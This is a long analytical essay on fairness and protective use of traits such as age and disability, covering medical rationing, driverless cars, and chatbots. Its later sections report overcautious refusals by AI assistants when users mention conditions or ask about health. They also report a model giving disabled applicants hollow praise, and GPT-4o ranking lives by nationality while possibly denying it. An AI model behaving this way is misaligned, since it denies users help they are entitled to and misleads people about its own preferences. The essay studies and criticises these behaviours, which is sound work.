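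Giving babies lower priority is hard to reconcile with the main reason for preferring the young. Persad and colleagues say that the young are worse off because they have had fewer years, and on that measure a baby is worse off than anyone. The lower priority for babies therefore needs the separate argument about plans and investment, which could also favour people whose parents spent more on them. Persad and colleagues avoid that result by counting the investment a person of that age was entitled to, whatever they actually received. In a later exchange, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) noted in *Standing By Our Principles* that their critics Kerstein and Bognar also put adolescents before infants, but for a different reason.

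The rules can lead to different choices between the same patients, as these invented pairs show. All the patients will die without treatment and are equally likely to survive with it.

| Pair of patients | Harris's fair innings | Most years saved | Complete lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 and 40, both would live to 80 | Coin toss | The 30-year-old | The 30-year-old, or a lottery if the claims are roughly equal |
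| Aged 35 and 50, both would live 20 more years | Coin toss | Tie | The 35-year-old |
| Aged 20 with 2 years left, aged 75 with 10 | The 20-year-old | The 75-year-old | Unclear, as youth and prognosis conflict |
| Aged two months and 20, both would live to 80 | Coin toss | The baby | The 20-year-old |

A designer who says only that a car or hospital should "take age into account" has not yet chosen between these columns.

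### Growing old under the same rule

Persad and colleagues deny that their system is ageist, since "everyone who is 65 years now was previously 25 years". The American philosopher Norman Daniels had worked out this defence in detail. In *Justice between Age Groups* (1983), he agreed that taking the vote away from old people would be as objectionable as taking it from women, but thought that rationing health care by age could be different. At the time, Britain's health service apparently refused dialysis to most people over 65.

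Daniels asked readers to think of youth and old age as stages of one life lived under the same health system, rather than think of the young and the old as rival groups. Because each person passes through both stages, a rule that treats the ages differently still treats everybody alike over a lifetime. It moves care from one part of a person's life to another, as people sensibly do with money when they save for retirement. A rule that favoured men over women would instead take care from some people and give it to others, because women don't become men as they age.

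A hypothetical example shows why someone might choose the age rule. Everyone has a one in ten chance of needing a scarce treatment at 40, when it would add 40 years of life, and the same chance at 75, when it would add 8. There is enough for about half the patients. If a lottery decides who is treated, people lose an average of about 2.4 years each. If every 40-year-old is treated and no 75-year-old is, they lose an average of 0.8 years. Someone who does not know when she will fall ill should prefer the age rule, even though she would be refused treatment if she needed it at 75.

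Daniels based the case on what prudent people would choose if they didn't know their own age, health or income. He did not base it on people agreeing to the rule, since women might also agree to a rule that wronged them. He suggested that prudent people would protect a normal range of opportunities at every stage of life, so the savings from refusing dialysis to the old might pay for help at home in old age. A car that spares the young in a crash gives old people no such benefit in return, although it does make people more likely to reach old age.

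The argument also assumes that people live under the rule for their whole lives, which isn't true of anyone who is already old when it begins. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, calls this the problem of fairness between birth cohorts and argues that it is more deeply connected to fairness between age groups than Daniels first thought. Driverless cars did not protect today's pensioners when they were 20, so this objection would remain serious for decades.

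Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, adds that although everyone who survives another year is a year older by the calendar, bodies wear out at different speeds, and some people never become old in body or behaviour. He also points out that some people die young, though a rule that favours the young does them no injustice. The point about bodies matters more for machines, because a car has no access to dates of birth and has to judge age from faces, posture and gait. People aged early by hard work or illness would lose the car's protection sooner than others born in the same year.

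### Unequal City

If fairness over whole lives were all that mattered, some unpleasant societies would be fair. Lippert-Rasmussen quotes an example from the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure's 2021 book *Justice Across Ages*. In Unequal City, old people live in miserable, overcrowded homes and young people live in lovely ones. Everyone has the good years first and the bad years later, so their whole lives are equally good.

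Bidadanure thinks the old people in this city still have a complaint about equality. Her principle is that institutions should enable people to "relate and stand as equals regardless of their age". In *Justice Across Ages*, a reply to her critics, Bidadanure (2023) considers a society in which everyone has free speech for the same number of years but cannot deal with their neighbours as equals for the rest of their lives. In her view, equal standing at one stage of life cannot make up for being exploited, humiliated or treated as an inferior at another, even if everyone takes a turn.

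*Justice Across Ages* limits what Daniels's reasoning can justify without rejecting it. In a review of the book, Clover explains that institutions must also keep people above two thresholds at every age. One protects them from deprivation, and the other guarantees a normal range of opportunities for their age.

An age rule for ventilators may not make old people inferiors, especially if hospitals use it for a few weeks in a pandemic and treat old people well the rest of the time. An age rule in every car is more likely to do so, because old people would live with it daily. But this is a prediction about how people would come to regard the old, and Lippert-Rasmussen objects that something is not unjust merely because it makes unequal relations likely. Bidadanure's principle therefore gives a reason to study the effects of such a rule and to drop it if they are bad, but it doesn't show that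 the rule is wrong from the start.

### A year in a wheelchair

Health economists often count the quality of the years a treatment adds as well as their number. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, gives a year in full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0. A year in poor health usually falls somewhere between, although a terrible one could fall below 0. For a patient who will die without treatment:

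expected QALYs = chance of survival × years gained × quality of each year

Persad and colleagues report that Britain's health service used a measure that rated moderately impaired mobility at 0.85. Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of surviving on a ventilator and would live for 20 more years if they survived, but one has moderately impaired mobility.

| Patient | Calculation | Expected QALYs |
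|---|---|---|
| Without a disability | 0.70 × 20 × 1 | 14.0 |
| With moderately impaired mobility | 0.70 × 20 × 0.85 | 11.9 |

A hospital that wanted the most QALYs would give the ventilator to the patient without a disability. It would do the same if her chance of survival were only 60%, because that still yields 12 QALYs. In 100 such pairs, 60 patients would then survive instead of 70, so the hospital would let ten more people die because it rated the survivors' years more highly.

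Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, described a kind of "double jeopardy" in which an accident leaves a woman with a disability, and the hospital later uses that disability as a reason to refuse her life-saving treatment. Harris had no objection to using QALYs to choose between two treatments for one patient. He accepted that a patient might prefer a short healthy life to a long one in severe discomfort, but that preference does not imply that she thinks a healthier stranger should live instead of her.

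Peter Singer and three colleagues defended QALYs in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*. As Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes explain, they asked what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which patient they would turn out to be. In the example with equal chances, a person behind the veil has the same 35% chance of surviving whichever patient gets the ventilator. If it always goes to the patient without a disability, she can expect 7 QALYs, compared with about 6.5 if a coin toss decides, and if she survives, she will be able to walk easily.

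Harris rejected both the veil of ignorance as a test and the assumption that some lives are worth less than others. A rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, defends allocating resources according to improvements in the length and quality of life.

Their argument works only if 0.85 is right for the people who live those years. Persad and colleagues point out that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anybody else does. Savulescu likewise says that people who are blind, deaf or paralysed report equal happiness once they have adapted. If their years are just as good, both patients have 14 QALYs to gain, and the person behind the veil has no reason to prefer either. The argument is also much less attractive when the patients' chances of survival differ. If those chances are 60% and 70%, she would have to accept a 30%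 chance of survival instead of 35% in return for an expected gain of 0.05 QALYs, which few people would do.

According to *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Oregon's attempts to use QALYs failed on anti-discrimination grounds, which brought the objection to national attention.

Daniels's defence of age rules does not justify giving disabled people lower priority. Most people expect to be old, but someone born with a disability never had an earlier period in which the rule favoured her. The fair-innings argument supports her claim. If each year with her impairment is worth 0.85 of a healthy year, then at 40 she has had the equivalent of 34 healthy years, while a 40-year-old in full health has had 40. Williams's reasoning would give her priority because he cared about a fair share of healthy life, whereas a hospital that maximises QALYs would use the same figure to give her lower priority.

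Counting remaining years also disadvantages some disabled patients, because some disabilities shorten life. This was one of the German court's reasons for rejecting it. A fair-innings rule prefers a patient of 30 with a muscle disease to anyone over 70 and gives her an equal chance against anyone under 70. Much of the case for protecting disabled patients therefore applies only to rules about life expectancy, and someone could reject all of those while accepting a rule about age.

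### Do years measure the person or the benefit?

People who want to count remaining years can deny that they rank anybody, because they can treat lost years as part of the harm and give everyone equal weight. This defence has some merit, since the rule treats a woman of 30 with 8 years left the same as a man of 80 with 8 years left, and so doesn't favour youth as such. The complete lives system, however, favours a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old even when both would gain 20 years. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) compares six formal ways of favouring the young, which under certain conditions would give priority to a younger patient who would gain no more than the older one.

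Harris replied that treating years equally is not the same as treating people equally. In his example, six patients would each gain one year from an operation, and George would gain seven from an operation that costs five times as much. The money could give George seven years or five of the others one year each, so a hospital that counts years would let five people die to save one. Each of the five might reasonably object that the hospital, in weighing every year equally, had given them no weight.

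Adding up years can also disadvantage the people it should help. Harris compared a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month with a drug that gives 1,000 people ten more years. The first adds 121,000 months of life and the second 120,000, but most people who favour counting years would still choose the second. They seem to care about large gains to individuals rather than the total.

The philosopher Frances Kamm offered a way to decide which differences between patients should count. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), she discussed a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. The second option does more good, but Kamm thought the first person should still have an equal chance to live, because curing a sore throat is an irrelevant good when a life is at stake.

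A disability that leaves life well worth living seems similar. Both ventilator patients stand to gain twenty more years, which is what matters most to them, and easier walking adds only a little to that. On this view the hospital should toss a coin, even if it believes easier walking makes life somewhat better. Years already lived are different. Persad and colleagues cite Kamm's idea that people who die young have had less of something supremely valuable, so age affects how badly someone needs to be saved.

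The same test gives remaining years a limited role. The difference between eight and ten more years is small and should not decide who lives, but the difference between four months and forty years is large and may matter. Harris admitted that such cases were a problem for his own view, since most people would give the last dialysis place to a patient who will live for ten years rather than one who will die in six months. A man of 80 with 8 years left may therefore lose treatment to a woman of 30 with 50 years left, and saying that their lives have equal worth is not enough to decide between them. His best objection is still Harris's argument that those 8 years are all he has.

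### Forty million choices

The largest survey on the subject was the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. It showed visitors pictures of a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their sex, age, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The website collected nearly 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

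Visitors preferred humans to animals, larger groups to smaller ones, and the young to the old, in that order of strength. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points, so the young were spared about three times in four. The preference was much weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Muslim countries. Visitors chose to take part, and many of them were young men with a university education, so their number is little evidence of how typical their views were.

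Studies using other methods have found similar preferences. In surveys that Savulescu describes, people preferred to save a younger patient even when both patients would live equally long afterwards. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports studies in which public preferences came closer to fair innings than to priority based on the severity of an illness or on the share of remaining health it takes away.

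The Moral Machine, however, made people choose a side. In a 2020 *Nature* paper, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray repeated the questions but added an option for the car to treat the two kinds of people equally. Most participants chose equality when it was available, though they still favoured the young when they had to pick a side.

Awad and colleagues defended their method in a published reply. A forced choice can reveal indifference, because people who don't care about age will spare the young and the old about equally often, and the visitors did not. People may also pick equality because it sounds respectable. But a preference that appears only when people can't choose equal treatment is weak support for a law based on it. Someone who has to choose may favour the child and still think that no manufacturer should make that choice in advance. The two studies measured different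 things, and a legislator deciding whether to ban age as a criterion needs Bigman and Gray's result, because their participants could choose equal treatment.

Savulescu thinks that surveys should carry some weight in policy, provided that several moral theories support the same result. He notes that utilitarians and people behind a veil of ignorance would both favour a patient of 20 over one of 60. Harris, by contrast, called it "outrageous in the extreme" to let sampled preferences decide who dies. The justification has to come mainly from moral theory, because Savulescu's respondents also preferred to save people without disabilities. If a majority's preference were enough to justify ranking patients by age, it would also justify ranking them by disability.

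Surveys are more useful for finding out which rules people could accept. In one of Savulescu's studies, 107 of 109 people said they would save five strangers in a lifeboat rather than one, so a coin-toss policy would have little support. When two patients' chances of survival were very close, such as 51% and 49%, many more respondents wanted a coin toss.

### The senior death discount

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried giving older people's deaths a lower value. In its analysis of the Clear Skies proposal on air pollution, an alternative estimate valued the death of someone under 70 at $3.7 million and the death of someone 70 or older at $2.3 million, about 37% less. The discount came from British survey research on what people of different ages would pay to reduce their own risk of dying on the roads. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and groups representing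 older people protested. In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, the agency's head, said the agency would stop using the figure. The White House budget office then advised other agencies against such adjustments.

The protest shows that the discount was unpopular, not that it was wrong. A better objection is that it applied to ordinary precautions, where nobody had to choose between an old person and a young one. Suppose a limit on pollution would cost $3 billion and prevent 1,000 deaths, all among people over 70. The limit would be worth its cost if preventing each death were valued at $3.7 million, but not at the discounted $2.3 million, so old people would breathe dirtier air because the government put a lower value on preventing their deaths.

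The agency's discount would also reduce the care a car takes around an old pedestrian. In the invented example, the car slows when this prevents more than 5 units of harm. Slowing for the man of 80 prevents 6.75 units, because he is so easily hurt. The discount lowers that to about 4.2, so the car would pass him at full speed. Weighting harm by remaining years instead, with 8 for him and 50 for a woman of 30, would lower the figure to about 1.1. Harris avoids this result because he lets a fair innings count only when rescuers cannot save everybody. Anyone who includes remaining years in the general measure of harm has to explain why frail old people should get less care than they do now.

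## When does extra care wrong the person it protects?

Treating old people's deaths as less important would leave them with too little care, but they can also get care they have good reason to refuse. Suppose a driverless taxi company learns that passengers over 80 are far more likely to die in a crash, and stops carrying them unless someone younger comes along. The company may be right about the danger and may value every life equally. A healthy 82-year-old woman who wants to visit a friend on her own can still object that she has lost a freedom other adults keep, and that nobody asked whether she wanted this protection.

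The arguments for extra care appeal to equal concern, power over vulnerable people and the duty to adapt to disability, but they don't justify everything people do in the name of protection. People who mean to protect someone may exclude her, talk down to her, force her to comply or mistake her for somebody else.

### Fertile women in a battery factory

Johnson Controls, an American company, made batteries, which contain a lot of lead. Lead absorbed by a pregnant worker can harm the fetus. In 1977 the company began to warn women about this, and asked those who still wanted to work with lead to sign a statement that they knew the risk. Between 1979 and 1983, eight employees became pregnant while they had high levels of lead in their blood. In 1982 the company replaced the warnings with what the EEOC (1991), the federal agency for equal employment, called a "broad exclusion of all fertile females"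 from jobs that exposed them to lead. A woman could keep such a job only if she had medical proof that she couldn't have children. Mary Craig had herself sterilised to keep her job. Elsie Nason, who was 50 and divorced, lost pay when the company moved her away from lead.

The workers' union sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled against the company. Justice Blackmun (1991) wrote for the majority in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* that excluding fertile women from jobs with lead exposure discriminated by sex, because fertile men could still choose whether to risk their reproductive health for a job. The policy did not protect men, despite evidence that lead harmed their fertility too. The company's kind motives did not make the policy legal. An employer could exclude women only if their sex affected how well they could do the work, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone.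 Blackmun left decisions about the welfare of future children to their parents.

The exclusion also covered far more women than it could help. Blackmun cited national figures that put the yearly pregnancy rate at about 9% among fertile women and about 2% among those over 30 in blue-collar jobs. At the lower rate, the company would have to exclude 100 women to prevent about two lead-exposed pregnancies a year.

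The company could say that it was protecting a future child, who can't agree to the risk, so its policy was not simple paternalism. That gives it a better defence than the taxi company has. Justice White and two colleagues thought that the cost of lawsuits over injured children might justify such a policy in some cases, although they too rejected the lower court's ruling for the company. But a strong reason to prevent a harm doesn't settle who should bear the burden of preventing it. Johnson Controls could have cut everybody's exposure to lead as far as possible, and offered a transfer at full pay to any man or woman who planned to have a child. The company would then have borne more of the cost. When a car slows for a child, its passengers lose a few seconds and the child loses nothing, whereas these women lost their jobs.

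### Pity and unwanted help

Some protection is disrespectful to the recipient but does no other harm. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, a 1999 article, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised the theory that a just society compensates people for bad luck, such as being born with a disability. She imagined the letters a State Equality Board would have to send with the cheques. The one to disabled people would say that their lives are, sadly, less worth living than other people's, and that the able-bodied are making up for it. The recipients would have more money, but the state would have told them they were inferior.

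Anderson distinguished compassion, which is noticing that someone is suffering and wanting to help, from pity, which involves comparing that person with oneself and looking down on them. A town might build the same ramp because wheelchair users are citizens with business in the town hall or because the councillors pity them. Defenders of compensation can therefore reply that the state could compensate people without expressing pity. This reply works less well for a chatbot, because its help consists of words. If it explains a bank transfer to a retired accountant as though she were six, the explanation itself is condescending.

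Researchers use the term benevolent ageism for kindness that assumes old people are incapable. CENIE, a Spanish research centre on ageing, gives the example of a banking chatbot that detects an older customer and offers simplified instructions without asking what she needs. Some older customers would welcome simpler instructions. The bank could find out which ones by offering that version to every customer, which would also help a confused 35-year-old.

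Unwanted help can do practical damage too. In a 1982 experiment, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer gave nursing-home residents a simple jigsaw puzzle to practise. Residents who got hands-on help did worse at it afterwards than residents who got only encouragement.

Chatbots reproduce some of the same assumptions. For *Double standards of generative AI chatbots* (2026), Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues interviewed five popular chatbots about people who use digital technology. The chatbots offered young people tips, creativity and exploration, but presented similar functions to old people as assistance and simplification. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) found stereotypes about decline and poor technology skills even in answers without explicit bias.

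Neither result shows how chatbots treat older users. A safety test that measured this would have to count condescension as a harm, as *GrandGuard* (2026) does. Its policy on chatbots for older people forbids mocking their frailty or talking to them like toddlers or pets, but permits saying plainly that hearing loss is common at their age.

Praise can also hide a low opinion of someone. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT assessed two CVs that differed only in whether they mentioned disability. ChatGPT often gave exaggerated praise to the applicant whose CV mentioned disability, while subtly playing down their experience.

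### A robot that makes patients take their medicine

Care robots already lay out patients' medicine and help with examinations. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered a robot that forces patients to take their medicine, supposedly for their own good, and concluded that patients must keep the right to decide. It took the same view of a car that won't start until its tired driver has had a break. The commission held that a system may remind and warn people, but that commands they have to obey are "no longer compatible with the concept of the autonomous human being".

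The members did not discuss an important difference between these examples. A patient who refuses a blood-pressure tablet mainly endangers himself, while a driver who falls asleep may kill someone in the next lane. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let the patient refuse, but it doesn't give the driver a right to endanger other people. The commission did leave lawmakers some room to decide, after weighing the interests involved, whether cars may give orders that drivers must obey.

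A robot would also need some way to tell a considered refusal from a confused one. A woman with dementia may push the tablet away because she hates the side effects, or because she believes somebody is poisoning her. English law presumes that an adult can decide, assesses capacity separately for each decision, and doesn't treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. Her age or diagnosis therefore wouldn't be enough to show whether she can make this decision, and the robot should fetch a nurse who can talk to her.

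Pressure can leave people with little choice even without force. A robot could repeat its reminder every two minutes or report each missed dose to the patient's insurer. The commission had a similar worry about car insurance that depends on how people drive, even though such insurance is officially voluntary.

### Adults in teen mode

A protective system can also pick out the wrong person. ChatGPT began estimating its users' ages on a large scale in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the process works like this:

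1. Software looks at signals such as the topics someone talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, the age of the account and the age they gave.
2. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, the account moves into a version called ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it also chooses the safer version.
3. A user whom the system moves out of the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
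4. Persona, an outside company, checks a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country.
5. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops estimating that person's age.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. This version also has break reminders and a feature that can recognise when a student seems to be taking a shortcut with homework and redirect them to step-by-step study. Many adults given this version would hardly notice the difference, but a novelist writing a violent love scene would, and so might a 45-year-old on an evening course who only wants to check an answer.

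The system can miss a teenager or restrict an adult. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would miss about 12 million of them. OpenAI's descriptions of the feature don't include the number of adults it restricts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that outsiders don't know how well it detects teenagers who gave a false age.

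The missing figure matters because most users are adults. In a hypothetical example, 900 adults and 100 teenagers use a chatbot, and the company can choose how readily its software restricts an account.

| Setting | Teenagers restricted | Teenagers missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 88 | 12 | 45 | 34% |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 135 | 59% |

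With the strict setting, the company catches seven more teenagers and restricts 90 more adults. That may be the right choice if a missed teenager could come to serious harm and an adult loses only ten minutes. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in its policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt. But this reasoning depends on adults being able to correct the mistake easily and on the restrictions doing some good.

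TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported early in 2026 that some adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode. Many were more bothered by having to provide more personal details to get out. One said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if asked for a selfie.

Some people can't easily use the correction. In *Help with age verification*, Seamus (2026) described losing access to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in May, after the company found signs that a child was using the account. Seamus uses a screen reader and posted on AppleVis, a forum for blind and partially sighted users of Apple products. The face check never worked, and Seamus regained access only in November, after a long struggle to get a state identity card into the camera's frame. Seamus doesn't mention an age, so the suspicion may have been right. Even so, a sighted adult could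 probably have completed the same check in minutes.

The benefit to teenagers is uncertain too. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) tested the mode with Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old girl, spent 15 minutes writing about cutting herself, and ChatGPT sent no alert to the linked parent. Other testers spent as long as an hour writing about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, also without an alert. Some of the other safeguards worked. These results weaken the argument that adults might reasonably accept restrictions because they keep teenagers safe.

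### Telling an assistant about a condition

Users also reveal traits themselves. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave eight AI models 176 harmless tasks that involved several steps and software tools. Yildirim ran each task with no information about the user, then with a few sentences about an ordinary job and hobbies, and then with the sentence "I have a mental health condition" added. The share of tasks the models refused often rose, as these four models show.

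| Model | No description | Ordinary description | Description with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The last column is a good reason to test newer models, but weak evidence that assistants refuse people because of a mental illness. More than half of the increase for Opus came from the ordinary description. After Yildirim corrected for testing eight models, the further increase from mentioning a mental health condition wasn't statistically significant for any of them. Mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness, which Yildirim tried on three models, didn't consistently have the same effect. The harmless tasks were also counterparts of malicious ones, which may make refusals more common than in everyday use.

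*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared the quality of 21 AI models' answers to 234 everyday questions and to versions of those questions about nine kinds of disability. For example, a question about how parents can support children's education at home became one about children with vision impairments. Another AI model graded the answers. The grade was at least 5% lower for the disability version in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 49% for GPT-4o, both now old models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, sometimes recommended Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments.

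These percentages may exaggerate the problem, because they count only the pairs in which the answer got worse. If grades varied at random, many would fall and about as many would rise. But Panda and colleagues found that average grades fell for Llama 3.1 8B when questions mentioned a visual impairment, so chance doesn't explain everything. The disability questions may also be harder, and the disabled person in them is often someone other than the user.

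Studies of chatbots and old age have mostly looked at stereotypes rather than refusals. One user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) was chatting about how alcohol affects people differently as they age, and the chatbot advised them to speak to a doctor. Users found such misreadings invalidating. A clinician could have asked what the person wanted to know.

Overcaution of this kind can also make the person it is meant to protect less safe. Someone who learns that mentioning epilepsy leads to vague answers may leave it out when asking about a medicine and miss a warning she needs. Ignoring what users disclose would not solve this, since assistants score better on some tests when they use it to answer more safely.

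### Two developers' rules

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT from the age of 13 and publishes principles for users under 18. These principles put teenagers' safety first and encourage real-world support, but also call for treating "teens like teens". ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. Anthropic's consumer service is for adults only. *Identity verification on Claude* lists use by someone under 18 as one reason for banning an account, and banned users can appeal through a form.

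Under Anthropic's rule, a 16-year-old student loses access to the whole tool, much as fertile women lost access to a whole class of jobs, although a minor has a weaker claim to decide for herself. Errors about age also do more harm under this rule. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager loses some kinds of content, while an adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a child can lose access to the account and every conversation in it. But by excluding teenagers, Anthropic avoids encouraging them to rely on safeguards that may fail.

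The companies' protections for vulnerable adults are less formal. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists the safety of vulnerable groups among the values to weigh. Under it, Claude should adapt if there are signs that a user is a minor, but avoid unfounded assumptions about age. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. OpenAI also says that it wants to "treat adults like adults", but it can't do that for an adult it has put in teen mode. Its age categories stop at 18, so an 82-year-old doesn't face a separate age check for being old.

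### The same data can protect or exploit

Software that slows a car for an old man has to estimate his age, and the same estimate would let it choose to hit him rather than someone younger when the brakes fail. A chatbot that detects signs of memory loss could explain a contract more plainly, but its owner could also use those signs to sell the user a subscription she will forget to cancel.

Fraudsters already buy data on potential victims. In 2021 Epsilon, an American marketing company, agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge over selling data on more than 30 million people to clients who ran frauds, many of which targeted the elderly. Epsilon hadn't collected the data to protect anyone, but a bank's list of customers who need protection from fraud would be just as useful to a criminal.

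Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company whose chatbot exploits signs of dementia to talk customers out of their savings could therefore break the law even if nobody there intended that result. If the chatbot only sells them a few unwanted magazines, the harm may be too small to count. The ban doesn't cover a self-driving car that steers at an old man, because the car injures him without exploiting a vulnerability to change his behaviour.

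Once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers to consider whether their product is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. They can do this by testing the product with disabled volunteers before release, without detecting disability in every user. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment and for access to essential services, but most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk in themselves.

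Neither article directly limits what a company may know about its users, but EU data-protection law generally bars a company from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. It also gives special protection to health data, including most information about disabilities, but not to data about age.

To correct a company's vague guess about her age, a user may have to give more exact information. OpenAI receives and stores a date of birth or an age estimate, though it never receives the user's selfie or identity document, which Persona deletes within seven days. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, Anthropic's privacy policy lets it collect images of identity documents, templates of users' faces, and the result of the check.

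Pedestrians have even less control. The German commission's rule lets a vehicle's keepers and users decide whether to pass on the data it generates. The old man at the kerb is neither, so the rule gives him no say over a record that he was there and looked frail.

### Conditions for protective use

A company or public body that wants to use a trait to protect people should meet five conditions:

1. There is good evidence that people with the trait face a higher risk and that the measure reduces it.
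2. No less restrictive measure would protect them about as well.
3. People can correct a mistake about themselves quickly, by a method that works for them.
4. Competent adults can decline the protection if the risk is mainly to themselves.
5. Nobody uses the information about the trait for any other purpose.

The taxi company has evidence that passengers over 80 are in more danger, but no evidence that a younger companion makes a crash less deadly. It could drive them more gently or help them with their seat belts. If some extra danger remained, the woman of 82 should be free to accept it, as she would be if she drove herself.

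How restrictive a measure may be is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose a ban on violent role play would prevent ten serious harms a year among teenagers, and a warning would prevent eight. Anyone who says the warning works "about as well" is accepting two more serious harms a year in return for more freedom. That trade might be reasonable for 17-year-olds but not for 13-year-olds, although neither group can decline protection as adults can.

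Correcting mistakes about age also conflicts with limiting data, because a user must reveal something about her age to prove it. A company can reduce the conflict by asking an outside checker only whether the user is an adult. The company needs a 16-year-old's date of birth so that the restrictions end on her 18th birthday, but it doesn't need one for a 41-year-old who has just proved her age.

Audits create a similar problem. If a car deletes its estimate of a pedestrian's age as soon as it has passed him, nobody can misuse the estimate later, but investigators can't check what the car did with it. Engineers could keep full records from test drives with volunteers, but keep them on public roads only after a crash. The AI Act contains a model for such limits. As adopted, it let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only with technical limits on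 reuse, and it required them to delete the data once they had corrected the bias.

A passing self-driving car can't give pedestrians a choice about how it treats them or a way to appeal. This matters little when it slows down for an old man at the kerb, because he loses nothing if it has misjudged his age. But he does need an assurance that the car won't use the same estimate as a reason to hit him instead of someone younger if its brakes fail a moment later.

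## Do present AI systems keep the two uses apart?

A company's written rules can't give that pedestrian the assurance he needs, because an AI system may not behave as its developer intended, so researchers have to test it. They have mostly tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, by asking the models whose life they would save, or by changing one detail about a patient and checking whether the medical advice changes. Tests of driving software have often examined an earlier step, whether the car detects the person at all.

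### Putting a price on lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders. They then gave every outcome a score, called its utility, so that the gap between two scores predicted how often a model would choose one over the other. To compare the lives of people from different countries, they fitted a curve for each group:

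utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

b reflects how much the model favours the group, and a reflects how much the number of people affects its choices. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

If the preference is real, it ranks lives. People survive in both options, so nationality changes neither the chance of harm nor its severity, and only the weight w can explain the choice.

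The figure of ten is less reliable. When a is the same for both groups, the exchange rate is e^(difference in b ÷ a). Suppose two models each choose the Japanese patients about two times in three when the numbers are equal, which corresponds to a difference in b of 0.46 under a standard assumption about noise. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6 American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 0.2, it is about 10. Both models favour Japanese patients equally strongly when the numbers are equal, but numbers affect the second model's choices so little that only a much larger group of Americans can outweigh the preference. This insensitivity to numbers would be a serious fault in software that allocates treatment, but it is different from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

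The wording of the question also affects the exchange rates. The original question didn't say what would happen to the people in the option the model turned down. When a critic reran the published code with wording that said one group would live and the other would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. The lead author replied that the original question deliberately compared two pieces of news about the world, and that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to one.

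*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when the questions included a neutral option. Most people responded similarly when Bigman and Gray added one to the Moral Machine questions. The paper also reports results for five models on 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

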